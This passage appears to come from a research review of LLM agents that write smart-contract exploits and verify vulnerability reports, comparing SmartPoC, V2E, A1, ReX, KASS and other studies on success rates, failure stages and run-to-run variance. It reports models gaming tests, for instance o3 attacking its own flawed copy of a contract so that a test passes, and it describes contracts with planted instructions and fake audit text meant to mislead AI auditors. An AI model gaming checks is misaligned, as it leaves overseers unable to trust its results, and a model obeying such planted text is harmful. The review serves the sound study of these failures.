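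*SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the model less freedom. It extracts the functions relevant to the report, has the model write a test, and feeds any errors back for up to five attempts. In tests written for 139 known flaws, 137 ran with this feedback and 25 ran without it.

A test can run even if the reported flaw doesn't exist. Chen and colleagues had experts repair the flaws in 239 samples but left the written reports unchanged, so every report was now false. DeepSeek-R1 still produced running tests for 121 of them, so accepting every test that ran would have confirmed about half of the false reports.

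SmartPoC compares the contract's state before and after the attack. For example, if the report claims that anyone can take over a contract, the test records who controls it at both points. This comparison rejected 119 of the 121 misleading tests. On the unrepaired contracts, SmartPoC confirmed about 85 percent of the flaws, and more than 98 percent of its confirmations were correct.

SmartPoC did worse on new reports. Chen and colleagues ran several analysis programs on 114 recently published projects and got 545 warnings, of which SmartPoC confirmed 236. Experts reviewed 85 of the confirmed warnings and found that 21 were wrong. Scaling up from the reviewed samples suggests that SmartPoC confirmed about one in six of the false warnings, compared with 2 of the 239 false reports about repaired contracts. This is partly because some of the warnings were very short and the model misread them.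 A model also chooses which part of the state to compare and judges whether a change supports the report, so a misunderstanding can carry over from the attack into the check on it.

I think Andersson and colleagues used a better check. They reran each test on the version of the project in which the developers had fixed the flaw, where a test that depends on the flaw should fail. Of the 50 tests that had run and passed, 32 failed on the fixed version. Six no longer compiled because the fix had changed the functions they called, and the researchers confirmed by hand that these were correct too. The other 12 passed even without the flaw. GLM 4.6 wrote seven of these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote two, so the problem depends a lot on the model. The main drawback is that this method needs a reliable fix, and many contracts that thieves have emptied never got one.

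V2E adds a profit requirement. It traces which public functions lead to the suspect code, has a model write an attack, and confirms the report only if the attack triggers the flaw and makes money. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 264 contracts that experts had sorted into 124 exploitable and 140 non-exploitable cases:

| Experts' label | V2E confirmed | V2E dismissed | V2E left for a person to check |
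|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable (124) | 102 | 7 | 15 |
| Not exploitable (140) | 9 | 71 | 60 |

V2E was right in 92 percent of its confirmations, but it reached no decision on more than a quarter of the contracts. It was also useful for filtering the output of other programs. Slither had raised 229 warnings on these contracts, of which 192 were false. V2E confirmed 29 of the 229 warnings, and only two of those were false, but it failed to confirm 10 of Slither's 37 true warnings.

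SmartPoC and V2E also use different definitions of a false alarm, so their false-positive rates are not comparable. Suppose anyone can make themselves the owner of a worthless token. SmartPoC could confirm this by recording the change of owner, while V2E would dismiss it as a false alarm because there is nothing to steal. V2E's standard suits a developer deciding which warnings to deal with first, but it would be a poor definition of a secure contract.

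### Passing tests that prove the wrong thing

Some of the failed checks came from models that replaced the code they were supposed to attack. In a simpler version of the PoCo experiment, OpenAI's o3 left out the real contract, wrote its own flawed copy and attacked that. The test compiled, ran and passed without using the contract in the report. Chen and colleagues saw models replace the target function with a vulnerable one, and called this cheating. SmartPoC now removes such replacements automatically before running a test, though the researchers acknowledge that subtler ones could get through.

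A model can also test the wrong claim without replacing anything. One report in PoCo's set described a rounding error. GLM 4.6's test reproduced the faulty arithmetic outside the contract, so it still passed after the developers fixed the contract. For the same report, o3's test checked that a rate changed between two situations, but the flaw was that the rate did not change.

Requiring a profit makes these mistakes rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Three of V2E's nine false confirmations occurred because the system had let the attacker deploy the contract, which made the attacker its legitimate owner, with permissions no outsider would have. Two more came from a wrong assumption about a token's value. The test recorded these profits, but an attacker could not have relied on making them on the live chain.

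A1's results on four of the VERITE incidents are less clear-cut. Its attacks made almost nothing, whereas the original thieves made between about $13,000 and $1 million from each incident. Gervais and Zhou inspected the attacks by hand and found that A1 had used a different strategy from the thieves, though one related to the same flaw. This is good evidence that the model had found a real vulnerability, but it comes from the inspection, not the profit check.

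Under A1's instructions, giving tokens to the test contract doesn't count, and the model must not use the simulator's special commands. These instructions are useful, but a model can ignore or misunderstand them, so the harness needs to enforce the important ones, and someone should read at least a sample of the successful attacks.

### Missed flaws

Execution can only test an attack that someone has written. If the model overlooks a flaw, there is nothing to run, and the harness records the same result as it would for a sound contract. A failure to find an attack therefore does not show that a contract is safe. In A1's evaluation, none of the 120 runs on the ten unsolved incidents produced a working attack, although thieves had exploited all ten contracts.

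A failed attempt to prove a report is also weak evidence that the report is false. When Chen and colleagues ran analysis programs on their set of 139 known flaws, experts reviewed 152 of the warnings that SmartPoC had rejected and found that 45 of them, or 30 percent, were correct. For the recently published projects, the figure was only 3 of 113, so the rate depends on the contracts and the warnings. V2E takes a more cautious approach and leaves many cases undecided. For example, it could not confirm some real flaws because the attack needed an input that the model couldn't calculate.

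A working attack can therefore disprove a model's claim that a contract is safe, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. A proof requires formal verification or another method that covers every possible input, and even then it applies only to the properties the user thought to specify.

### Misleading text inside contracts

A contract's author can make a model more likely to wrongly judge the contract safe. Schefold (2026), in *The Deception Delta*, tested this with 13 contracts written for the study and never deployed on a public blockchain. Nine contained a disguised way for a privileged party to take the depositors' money, two had an undisguised version, and two were harmless. The models saw only the bytecode and assessed it in one response, without tools. The study collected 8,528 usable responses from 22 models, using six prompts and five repetitions.

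The models detected the undisguised thefts in 41.0 percent of responses and the disguised ones in 21.0 percent. They relied heavily on text even when the theft was undisguised. The two undisguised contracts used the same mechanism, but the models detected the theft in 49.8 percent of responses for the one with descriptive wording and 32.1 percent for the one without.

One disguised contract included fabricated documentation of a security audit. Models identified its mechanism in 49.4 percent of responses, more than for any other disguised contract, perhaps because the false explanation drew attention to the relevant code. But many of these responses correctly described how the money would leave and then accepted the explanation that this was normal accounting, which Schefold calls rationalization. By the study's main scoring method, rationalizations made up 63 percent of the detections, so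 only about 18 percent of all responses to this contract correctly warned about the mechanism. The exact share is uncertain because the language models that judged the responses often disagreed about which were rationalizations, and the study's primary judge model alone found fewer than half as many.

One prompt gave the models a checklist that required specific answers. For the contract with the fake audit, this prompt produced 32 correct warnings, more than any other prompt, but also 45 hallucinated ones, in which the model described a theft mechanism that the contract didn't have. The other prompts produced between two and nine hallucinations each. Requiring detail seems to have made the models give definite answers whether or not they had understood the code.

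Two of the contracts contained planted instructions addressed to the model. Telling models to ignore them made no meaningful difference on average. Of the 656 responses that failed to report any theft in these two contracts, 292 nevertheless quoted or named the planted instructions.

General warnings were not much use either. Models gave an elevated risk rating to the contract with the fake audit in 69.2 percent of responses, and to a similar but harmless contract in 69.3 percent. The models' descriptions of specific mechanisms distinguished the two contracts much better than the ratings did.

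The overall effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It rests on only two undisguised contracts, and it was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for chance differences between contracts. Two simpler measures that didn't depend on judge models showed smaller drops, of 6.5 and 11.4 percentage points. Schefold developed the disguises by testing them against Claude Opus, which still did best, detecting about three quarters of the disguised thefts. Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

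The results also come from an unusually hard task. In a smaller test with eight models, detection rose from 41.7 percent with bytecode to 97.9 percent with source code, and every response identified the theft in the contract with the fake audit. An agent that can read the source and run transactions can check a reassuring description against what the code does.

Gervais and Zhou acknowledge that a contract's text could mislead A1 even though it has tools, for instance if a stored sentence declares the contract secure. A1's tool for removing comments may not help, because text stored as data is part of the program. Such a sentence can't make a worthless attack pass the profit check, but it could lead the model to stop looking for an attack, and the harness would then record an ordinary failure.

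## Where multi-step attacks broke down

Since a profit check records all failed attacks alike, someone has to read an agent's log to learn how far it got. An attempt has roughly six stages:

1. **Understand the contract.** The agent collects the code and the state of the chain and works out which other contracts matter.
2. **Find the flaw.** It identifies something the contract allows but shouldn't.
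3. **Plan.** It chooses the steps, their order and the amounts that would turn the flaw into a gain.
4. **Write working code.** It turns the plan into code that compiles and runs.
5. **Interpret errors.** It works out from a failed test whether the code or the plan was wrong.
6. **Judge whether to continue.** It decides whether the attack is worth more effort.

Agents usually repeat the later stages several times. An early failure can also hide a later one, because a plan can't be tested if the code never compiles. Counts of failures by stage therefore show where attempts stopped, but not every fault in them.

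### Understanding the contract and finding the flaw

Some of the best evidence on the first two stages comes from *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a study of a defence meant to make deployed contracts harder for models to scan. The researchers first measured how well models did without the defence. They gave three agents the addresses of 387 contracts that thieves had exploited, in an environment based on SCONE-bench. The agents had 45 minutes and one run per contract, with no hint about the flaw. A judge model then compared each report with a written record of the exploit's cause.

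GLM 5.2 described the complete cause for 30 percent of the contracts, GPT-5.5 for 26 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 for 14 percent. The overall figure was 23.5 percent, or 42.3 percent including reports that identified only part of the cause. An agent that reported a different but real flaw got no credit, so these figures may understate how often the agents found something exploitable. Even so, finding the flaw seems hard for an agent that starts with only an address.

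The defence moves the contract's working code behind additional addresses, which the agent has to trace. It reduced the overall rate from 23.5 to 6.6 percent. The three models failed at different stages. On the 341 contracts with the simpler original structure, GPT-5.5 reconstructed and read the main contract's code in only three cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23, and both mostly failed to understand the contract. GLM 5.2 reconstructed the code in 202 cases but named the complete cause in only 44, so it more often failed to identify the cause.

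Misunderstandings of this kind also occurred in A1. For one of the ten thefts that no model could reproduce, Gervais and Zhou found that in many attempts the model had searched for a market on the wrong version of an exchange, so the attack would have failed however well its code was written.

### Planning an attack with several steps

The type of flaw made a large difference to A1's results. Gervais and Zhou sorted their 36 incidents by type and counted successful runs, with 12 runs per incident. These are the three largest groups:

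| Type of flaw | Incidents | Solved at least once | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token accounting | 13 | 6 | 12% |
| Access control | 9 | 7 | 40% |
| General logic | 7 | 6 | 44% |

An access-control flaw lets anyone use a function meant only for the owner, so theft often takes only a few steps. Token-accounting flaws involve tokens with unusual rules, such as a fee on every transfer, which can make an exchange's records differ from what it holds. To profit from the difference, an attacker usually needs to take several steps in the right order and with the right amounts. Seven of the ten incidents A1 did not solve involved token-accounting flaws.

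In eight of the ten unsolved incidents, at least some attempts were partly right, for instance using the right contract but the wrong order or amounts. A1's instructions also asked for conceptually simple attacks, which may have discouraged longer ones. At least one unsolved theft depended on time passing between steps, which the harness did not naturally allow, so that failure is weak evidence about the models. The comparison also rests on few incidents, and 12 runs on the same contract are not independent tests.

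*Prompt to Pwn* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) more directly compares attacks on one contract with attacks across several. Its system, ReX, gives a model a vulnerable contract and information about where the flaw is. The model writes an attack and a test, and ReX compiles and runs them and returns any errors. An attempt succeeds if it breaks a safety rule for that type of flaw, for example by increasing the attacker's balance without permission, even if it makes no profit.

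The main experiment used SmartBugs-Curated, a public collection of small contracts with labeled flaws. The results cover 114 contracts in eight classes, although an appendix describes the set as having 56. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 73 of the 114, Claude Opus 4 on 68, GPT-4.1 on 64, DeepSeek-R1 on 54 and Qwen3 Plus on 33. Together, the five models succeeded in 76 percent of attempts on arithmetic flaws, which tend to follow a fixed pattern within one function. They succeeded in 40 percent of attempts on front-running, where the attacker must get a transaction in before someone else's, though only four contracts had this flaw.

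The models did much worse on real thefts. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced working attacks for four of the 38 incidents in ReX's second dataset, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 produced one each. The first version of the paper described Gemini's result as four out of ten cases, or 40 percent. If the right denominator is the whole dataset, the success rate is 11 percent.

The first version also stated that the three best models exceeded 80 percent in most vulnerability classes. Its results didn't support this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 80 percent only on arithmetic flaws. The latest version concludes more cautiously that models can exploit "a non-trivial subset" of vulnerabilities, and adds an explicit definition of success and a breakdown of the errors.

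According to Xiao, Li and colleagues, the successful attacks overwhelmingly targeted single contracts, and the models did not exploit cross-contract flaws. However, they don't report separate success rates for the two kinds of incident, and only four of the 38 are labelled cross-contract. Two of Gemini's four successes illustrate the pattern. In one, the human expert's attack went through several contracts, but the model found a simpler route through one. In the other, the model created tokens it had no right to but never turned them into money, so A1's profit check would have rejected the attack.

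The number of contracts may not be the main difficulty. In another experiment, Xiao, Li and colleagues took 16 small contracts that Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.1 had already exploited and split the logic of each into separate contracts. Gemini still exploited 13 of the 16, and GPT-4.1 exploited 14. The models were given all the code, whereas the agents in the defence study had to trace addresses. In real cross-contract thefts, the attacker also has to understand how money moves through the financial system the contracts belong to.

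Contract length doesn't seem to explain the failures either. Two of the four real contracts that Gemini exploited had more than 800 lines of code, and length was only weakly associated with success. With so few successes, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### An experiment on price manipulation

In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason of a16z crypto, part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, tested a type of attack in which planning is especially important. Their 2026 experiment used 20 past thefts on Ethereum in which the attacker distorted a price that a contract relied on. It is often easy to see that such a price can be moved, but much harder to profit from moving it.

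The agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, with standard developer tools and a forked copy of the blockchain. Park and Gleason told it to look for a price-manipulation flaw and gave it a contract's address, but not the mechanism or the other contracts involved. An attack counted as a success if it made more than $100. An earlier result was inflated because the agent had access to records of the real thefts. After the researchers blocked that access, the agent succeeded in two of the 20 cases, or 10 percent.

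Park and Gleason then gave the agent written guidance derived from the same 20 incidents, including a classification of the flaws, a procedure for investigating a contract and templates for several kinds of attack. Success rose to 14 of 20, or 70 percent. The rise is far too large to be chance, even with only 20 cases. But the guidance covered every type of flaw in the test, so 70 percent is not an estimate of how the agent would do on new thefts. They intended it as an upper bound, to see whether the agent would still fail when it had almost everything it needed to know.

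It still failed in six cases. Park and Gleason report that the agent had identified the core flaw in every failed case, and they describe three kinds of error:

- **A missing step.** The agent assembled most of the attack but never combined its parts in the way that made the real one profitable.
- **A wrong assumption about the source of the profit.** The agent looked in one place, found too little money and concluded that the attack could not work.
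- **A wrong estimate.** The agent had the right strategy, calculated that it would make too little and dropped it.

The first failure is in planning, and the third is in judging whether to continue. The second involves both, since the bad plan led to the decision to stop.

The researchers infer that the agent failed because multi-step attacks are complex, not because it lacked knowledge. That fits the six failures that remained after guidance, but guidance had removed 12 of the original 18. Missing knowledge therefore seems to have been the larger problem at first, since the agent could name a flaw without knowing how people usually exploit it.

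### Writing code and interpreting errors

Most failures in ReX came from the code. Xiao, Li and colleagues attribute 42 percent of failed attempts to errors in Solidity syntax and 33 percent to incorrect or incomplete tests. In another 15 percent, the code ran but did not break the safety rule, and in 10 percent the model had reasoned wrongly about the contract's state or control flow. The researchers see this as evidence that models are mainly limited by their reasoning. A more natural reading is that three quarters of the failed attempts stopped at the coding stage, although some of those may also have had bad plans.

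Feedback raised the success rate from 27 percent with a single attempt to 58 percent when the model had up to four turns to correct its work. The first attempt often contained a plausible plan with one or two mistakes in the details. The improvement is more informative than the exact rates, because the rates for individual types of flaw don't match the main results. For example, the rate for reentrancy flaws (the type in the earlier example of overlapping withdrawals) was 71 percent after repair, but no model exceeded 63.3 percent on them in the main experiment.

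KASS (July 2026) makes it possible to distinguish bad code from bad plans. *Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three agents. One plans the attack using past audit reports, one writes the code, and one runs it. When a test fails, the third agent first tries to repair the code. If that doesn't work, the system sends the problem back to the planner for a new strategy.

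They tested KASS on 104 contracts from SmartBugs-Curated and told it the type and location of each flaw. With GPT-5.1, the full system succeeded on 98 contracts, or 94.23 percent. The researchers then removed each form of correction in turn:

| Model | Full system | Without code repair | Without replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.23% | 22.4% | 78.85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.62% | 30% | 65.38% |
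| Gemini-3-Flash | 84.62% | 68.7% | 48.08% |

GPT-5.1 usually had a workable plan but rarely wrote working code the first time. Gemini-3-Flash wrote cleaner code but more often needed a new plan. Two studies that each used a different one of these models could have disagreed about whether planning or coding is harder.

Without KASS, GPT-5.1 succeeded on 33.65 percent of the contracts when asked to write the attack directly, compared with 9.62 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 4.81 percent for Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-5.1 solved 73.33 percent of the arithmetic cases but only 12.90 percent of the reentrancy cases. Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest that models learn simple errors better in training than complex attacks. The reentrancy figure is poor evidence for this, because most of the failures were refusals.

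Claude Code, a general coding agent with access to tools, succeeded on 20.19 percent of the contracts when running DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 84.62 percent for KASS with the same model. Claude Code often wrote tests that deployed the contract or printed messages but never tried the attack. KASS made a similar mistake in a further test on 11 real contracts from public vulnerability databases. It succeeded on nine, but for the other two it wrote passing tests that never called the vulnerable function.

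One of KASS's failures on SmartBugs-Curated came from the plan, not the code. The planner identified the flaw but missed a condition requiring time to pass between two steps. A1 also failed on a theft that depended on time, but at least partly because of the harness, a difference that a list of scores would not show.

KASS's success rates are impressive, but the contracts were easy targets compared with those in real thefts. They averaged between 44 and 130 lines, depending on the class, and each had a known flaw in a known place. Even so, running and repairing the code took about 58 percent of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) and 71 percent of the time.

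### Smaller gains from later attempts

A1's models could also correct their attacks over repeated executions, though later executions generally helped less. Averaged over the six models, the second execution raised the success rate by 9.7 percentage points, the third by 3.7, the fourth by 5.1 and the fifth by 2.8.

Part of the decline is to be expected. Runs end when they succeed, so fewer remain at each step, and those that do tend to involve harder contracts. It is more informative to look at the share of the remaining runs that succeeded at each execution, which follows from the counts that Gervais and Zhou published:

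| Execution | Runs still going | Succeeded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 432 | 32 | 7.4% |
| Second | 400 | 42 | 10.5% |
| Third | 358 | 16 | 4.5% |
| Fourth | 342 | 22 | 6.4% |
| Fifth | 320 | 12 | 3.8% |

Second executions succeeded more often than first executions, even though the easiest cases had already been solved. This is good evidence that the models learned something from the first error. The results after the second execution are noisier. About one in 27 of the remaining runs still succeeded on the fifth execution, so a higher execution limit would probably have produced some more successes, though each would have taken more and more executions.

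The quality of the feedback matters as well as the amount. Some of the exchanges in A1's unsolved incidents returned the same general error for many different mistakes, so a model couldn't tell from the error whether its plan or an amount was wrong. Gervais and Zhou found that models then tended to submit variations on the same trade instead of considering a different kind of attack.

### Inability and giving up

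An agent may also stop when it could have succeeded. Park and Gleason originally required a profit of $10,000. The agent would make a rough estimate, decide that it could not reach $10,000 and abandon the search, even when the real attack had caused more than $1 million in damage. When they lowered the requirement to $100, the same agent pursued the same strategies for longer and succeeded in more cases, though the researchers don't say how many more.

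A lower requirement can raise the success rate in two ways. First, it can keep an agent from giving up on an attack that would have met the higher one too. Suppose a strategy would make $50,000, but the agent estimates that it would make $4,000. The agent gives up if told to make at least $10,000, but finishes the attack if told to make at least $100. Second, a lower requirement can count smaller attacks as successes. If the strategy really would make $4,000, the agent may do exactly the same work under both requirements, but the attack counts as a success only under the lower one.

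Park and Gleason saw the agent become more persistent, so the $10,000 requirement had probably been making it give up on some attacks. To measure how often this happened, someone could tell the agent that any profit above $100 counts, then score the finished attacks against both amounts. If the agent makes more than $10,000 from a contract it abandoned under the higher requirement, that would count as a case of giving up.

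If an agent can't work out an attack, an attacker needs a better model or has to supply the missing idea, but if the agent stops because of a pessimistic estimate, changing its instructions may be enough. A benchmark that counts both as failures will then understate what the model can do. However, an agent that never gives up would waste a lot of money, since most contracts have no profitable flaw.

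### Is discovery or execution the bottleneck?

The EVMbench team and its critics disagree about which part of an attack is hardest. According to Peng and colleagues, the original EVMbench paper concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck." When an agent received context from people, its exploit score rose from 65.2 to 95.7 percent. Peng and colleagues argue that their own results directly contradict this, since their agents detected up to 65 percent of the flaws in recent thefts but exploited none.

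The chance of a complete attack can be treated as the chance of finding the flaw multiplied by the chance of exploiting it once found. On EVMbench, the agent succeeded on 65.2 percent of tasks without hints and 95.7 percent with them. If the hints only revealed the flaw, the agent found about 68 percent of the flaws by itself (0.652 / 0.957), and almost all of the loss without hints came from failing to find the flaw. If the hints also explained how to exploit it, this calculation overstates how much of the loss came from discovery. The percentages also fit 15 and 22 successes out of 23 tasks, so the difference may come from only seven tasks.

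The same reasoning suggests the opposite for the recent thefts. Even the agent with the lowest detection score found 30 percent of the flaws. At that rate, agents would have found the flaw in about 33 of the 110 pairings of agent and incident, yet they exploited none. This estimate is rough because detection and exploitation were separate tasks, but failure to find the flaws is unlikely to explain all 110 failures.

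The two sets of tasks differ enough to account for much of the disagreement, since the recent thefts left all the preparation to the agents and gave them no hints. Tests that did give away some information about the flaw also produced very different results:

| Test | Information given | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, with hints | Context from people | Curated flaws | 95.7% |
| KASS with GPT-5.1 | Type and location | 104 small contracts | 94.23% |
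| CyberChainBench with GPT-5.5 | Type and function | 200 thefts | 43.7% of the thief's profit, on average |
| ReX with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Location | 38 real incidents | 4 successes |
| Park and Gleason, tools alone | Type | 20 price manipulations | 10% |
| Park and Gleason, guided | Type and guidance from the same thefts | 20 price manipulations | 70% |

These figures come from different models and use different definitions of success, so their exact order means little. But agents that already knew about the flaw did well on small or curated contracts and much worse on most of the real thefts, which suggests that finding the flaw was not always the main obstacle.

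The evidence that discovery is easy is also weaker than it appears. Park and Gleason found that their agent had identified the flaw in every failed attack, but they had told it what type of flaw to look for. The agents in the defence study had no such hint and gave the complete cause only 23.5 percent of the time. Whether finding the flaw is harder than exploiting it depends on the attack. Finding it may be the harder stage in a short attack on an access-control flaw and the easier one in price manipulation.

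The newest models tested may have overcome both obstacles on some contracts. Claude Mythos Preview got a perfect score on the updated SCONE-bench without any hint about the flaws. But the score counts the best of eight runs, so it doesn't show how often a single run would have failed, or at which stage.

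## How much results varied from run to run

An agent can fail on a contract in one run and exploit it in the next, even with the same model, harness and block number. This happened often in the A1 evaluation, where Gervais and Zhou ran each of six models twice on every incident. At least one run succeeded for 80 pairs of model and incident, but for 36 of those pairs the other run failed. A success rate therefore depends partly on how many runs the researchers made and how they combined the results.

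### Why identical set-ups give different runs

A language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe in *The Token Not Taken* how the effect of this random choice can grow in an agent. A different token can lead to a different tool call, and that call's output changes the model's input for every later step.

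*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how soon runs of the same task diverge. Three models tried to fix bugs in real software, using 500 tasks and ten runs of each set-up, for a total of 60,000 runs. With one of the models, DeepSWE, the typical pair of runs on the same task diverged at the fifth token. In an example with another model, two runs shared their first 93 tokens and then phrased the next step slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder, read more of the code and fixed the bug.

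An agent attacking a contract could go wrong in the same way, by settling on the wrong function early and spending the rest of the run on it. A1's design may make this harder to escape, because after a failed execution the harness prompts the model to keep all the knowledge and reasoning in its existing code. This helps the model avoid repeating mistakes but can also preserve a bad idea. A new run starts without that history, so it is not equivalent to a few more executions in the old one.

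When runs have a time limit, differences in speed can change whether they succeed. In A1, o3-pro's successful runs took from about 4 to 54 minutes. CyberChainBench stops its agents after 30 minutes and SCONE-bench after 60, so an agent near the limit could fail only because the provider's servers were busy. Some of Peng and colleagues' detection runs timed out before the agent submitted a report.

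In many agent tests, websites and databases also change between runs. A fork at a fixed block removes most of this variation, but A1 still relied on outside services for old blockchain data and prices. Gervais and Zhou warn that these services may change or limit requests.

The model can also change. Some providers let developers set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, but one provider, Cohere, warns that model updates may invalidate it. Even a model that anyone can download may perform differently depending on which company runs it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists likely reasons, including differences in how companies format prompts, compress the model and run the calculations. Gervais and Zhou sent their requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many providers, and asked for the most precise version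 of each model. They also finished within a week, which left little time for updates.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Developers can control the randomness of the draws with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output. Anthropic's *Method*, a page of documentation for developers, warns that results will not be fully deterministic even at zero.

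This happens because computers round these numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice, for a total of 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101.

A provider processes requests from many customers in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the servers are. The standard software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the results. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny differences can change which token the model outputs when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. The model then generates the rest of its output from a different text.

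Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* demonstrates this with a later version of the Qwen3 model used in A1. The company sent the model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

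When Thinking Machines Lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the time for the same work from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for another version of the change. Researchers can make such changes only on servers they control, which rules out models like o3-pro that their developers keep private.

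Temperature zero can also make an agent worse. In the bug-fixing tests, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE solved an average of 31.4 percent of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at zero, using the same harness. Scores still varied at zero, where another model, Qwen3-32B, scored between 19.8 and 25.2 percent over ten runs. The typical pair of DeepSWE runs did stay identical for longer at zero, diverging at the 56th token instead of the fifth.

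### Counting repeated runs

The simple formulas for the any-of-k and all-of-k rates, 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k, require p, the chance that a single run succeeds. In practice, researchers know only that c of the m runs they made on a task succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues use formulas that consider every way of choosing k of those m runs:

- Any-of-k: 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
- All-of-k: C(c, k) / C(m, k)

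Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of ten runs. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those runs, 21 include only failures, so the estimated any-of-5 rate is 1 − 21/252, or about 92 percent. The estimated all-of-5 rate is zero because only three runs succeeded.

Researchers should calculate these rates for each task and then average them. If they average p over tasks first and put the result into the simple formulas, they will overestimate the any-of-k rate and underestimate the all-of-k rate whenever some tasks are harder than others.

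### A1's two runs per incident

Gervais and Zhou published the outcome of every run, which makes it possible to see how often A1's models repeated a success. These counts are a calculation from their table of results. Each model had two runs at each of 36 incidents:

| Model | Solved in first run | Solved in second run | Solved at least once | Solved twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 18 | 21 | 23 | 16 |
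| o3 | 17 | 14 | 19 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Qwen3 MoE | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 |

The same data give four different success rates for o3-pro:

- **88.5 percent:** it solved 23 of the 26 incidents that any model solved.
- **63.9 percent:** it solved 23 of all 36 incidents at least once.
- **54.2 percent:** it succeeded in 39 of its 72 runs.
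- **44.4 percent:** it solved 16 of the 36 incidents twice.

All four figures are arithmetically correct, but only 54.2 percent estimates the chance that a single run on a similar incident would succeed. The 88.5 percent figure is the least useful for prediction because it leaves out the ten hardest incidents, which nobody could have identified before running the test.

A1's headline result has a similar problem. In describing their economic model, Gervais and Zhou call 62.96 percent a "per-attempt success rate" on the VERITE incidents, but that figure combines six models with two runs each. Of the 324 individual runs on those incidents, 72 succeeded (22 percent), and o3-pro succeeded in 26 of its 54 (48 percent). This seems to be mainly a wording error, since their estimates of how often A1 would finish before a thief match the rates for individual runs.

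Rankings and the gaps between models also changed between runs. In the first run, o3-pro solved one more incident than o3, and in the second it solved seven more. Gemini 2.5 Flash came last in the first run but beat DeepSeek R1 in the second. Rankings can also depend on whether we count incidents solved at least once or only those solved twice. DeepSeek R1 had 12 successful runs and Qwen3 had 13, but R1 solved more incidents at least once and Qwen3 solved more of them twice. These numbers are too small to show that R1 is less consistent.

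An average success rate gives a misleading picture of how o3-pro's successes were distributed. If it had a 54.2 percent chance on every incident, the expected results would have been quite different from the actual ones:

| Result for o3-pro | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Solved twice | 10.6 | 16 |
| Solved once | 17.9 | 7 |
| Never solved | 7.6 | 13 |

The difference arises because some incidents were much easier than others. In the second run, o3-pro solved 16 of the 18 incidents it had solved in the first, but only 5 of the 18 it had failed. Across all six models, the second run succeeded after 75 percent of first-run successes and 13 percent of first-run failures.

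Two runs are not enough to predict the results of eight. If o3-pro always solves 13 of the 36 incidents, never solves nine and has a 50 percent chance on each of the other 14, it would, on average, solve 75 percent of the incidents at least once in eight runs and 36 percent in all eight. If it instead has a 90 percent chance on each of 20 incidents and a 10 percent chance on each of the other 16, those figures become 81 and 24 percent. Both assumptions fit the actual results about equally well.

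### Best-of-eight scoring

SCONE-bench's main results count a contract as exploited if any of eight runs succeeded, a measure Xiao and colleagues call Best@8. The revenue figures also use the best run, so an agent that made $1,000 in each of seven runs and $100,000 in the eighth would get credit for $100,000.

Xiao and colleagues found that extra runs raised revenue less for newer models than for models from a year earlier. They suggest that newer models need fewer tries to find their best attack. That is plausible, but some decline in the benefit of extra runs is inevitable as models improve. If a model has a 20 percent chance of solving a contract, eight runs raise this to 83 percent, a gain of 63 percentage points. A model that starts at 60 percent can gain at most 40. Revenue is also limited by the amount of money in a contract. The finding therefore shows that newer models get more out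 of each run, but not that they are more consistent than their higher success rates would imply.

A1's results fit this pattern only loosely. Using both runs instead of one increased the number of incidents solved by an average of 18 percent for o3-pro and 67 percent for DeepSeek R1, but only 23 percent for Qwen3, one of the weaker models.

Best-of-eight scoring also makes it hard to interpret Claude Mythos Preview's perfect score on the 12 contracts in the updated SCONE-bench. A model with a 50 percent chance of solving each contract in a single run would get a perfect score about 95 percent of the time, and a model with a 30 percent chance would get one about half the time.

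### Repeated runs on other tasks

Some of the most detailed repeated-run results from 2026 are for agents doing other kinds of work, such as coding. *ORAgentBench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on 107 problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. *AgentLens* (2026) tested GLM-5.1 five times on 32 combinations of a coding scenario and a type of user. Bjarnason and colleagues made ten runs per task and used them to estimate the rates for five:

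| Agent and task | Runs | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
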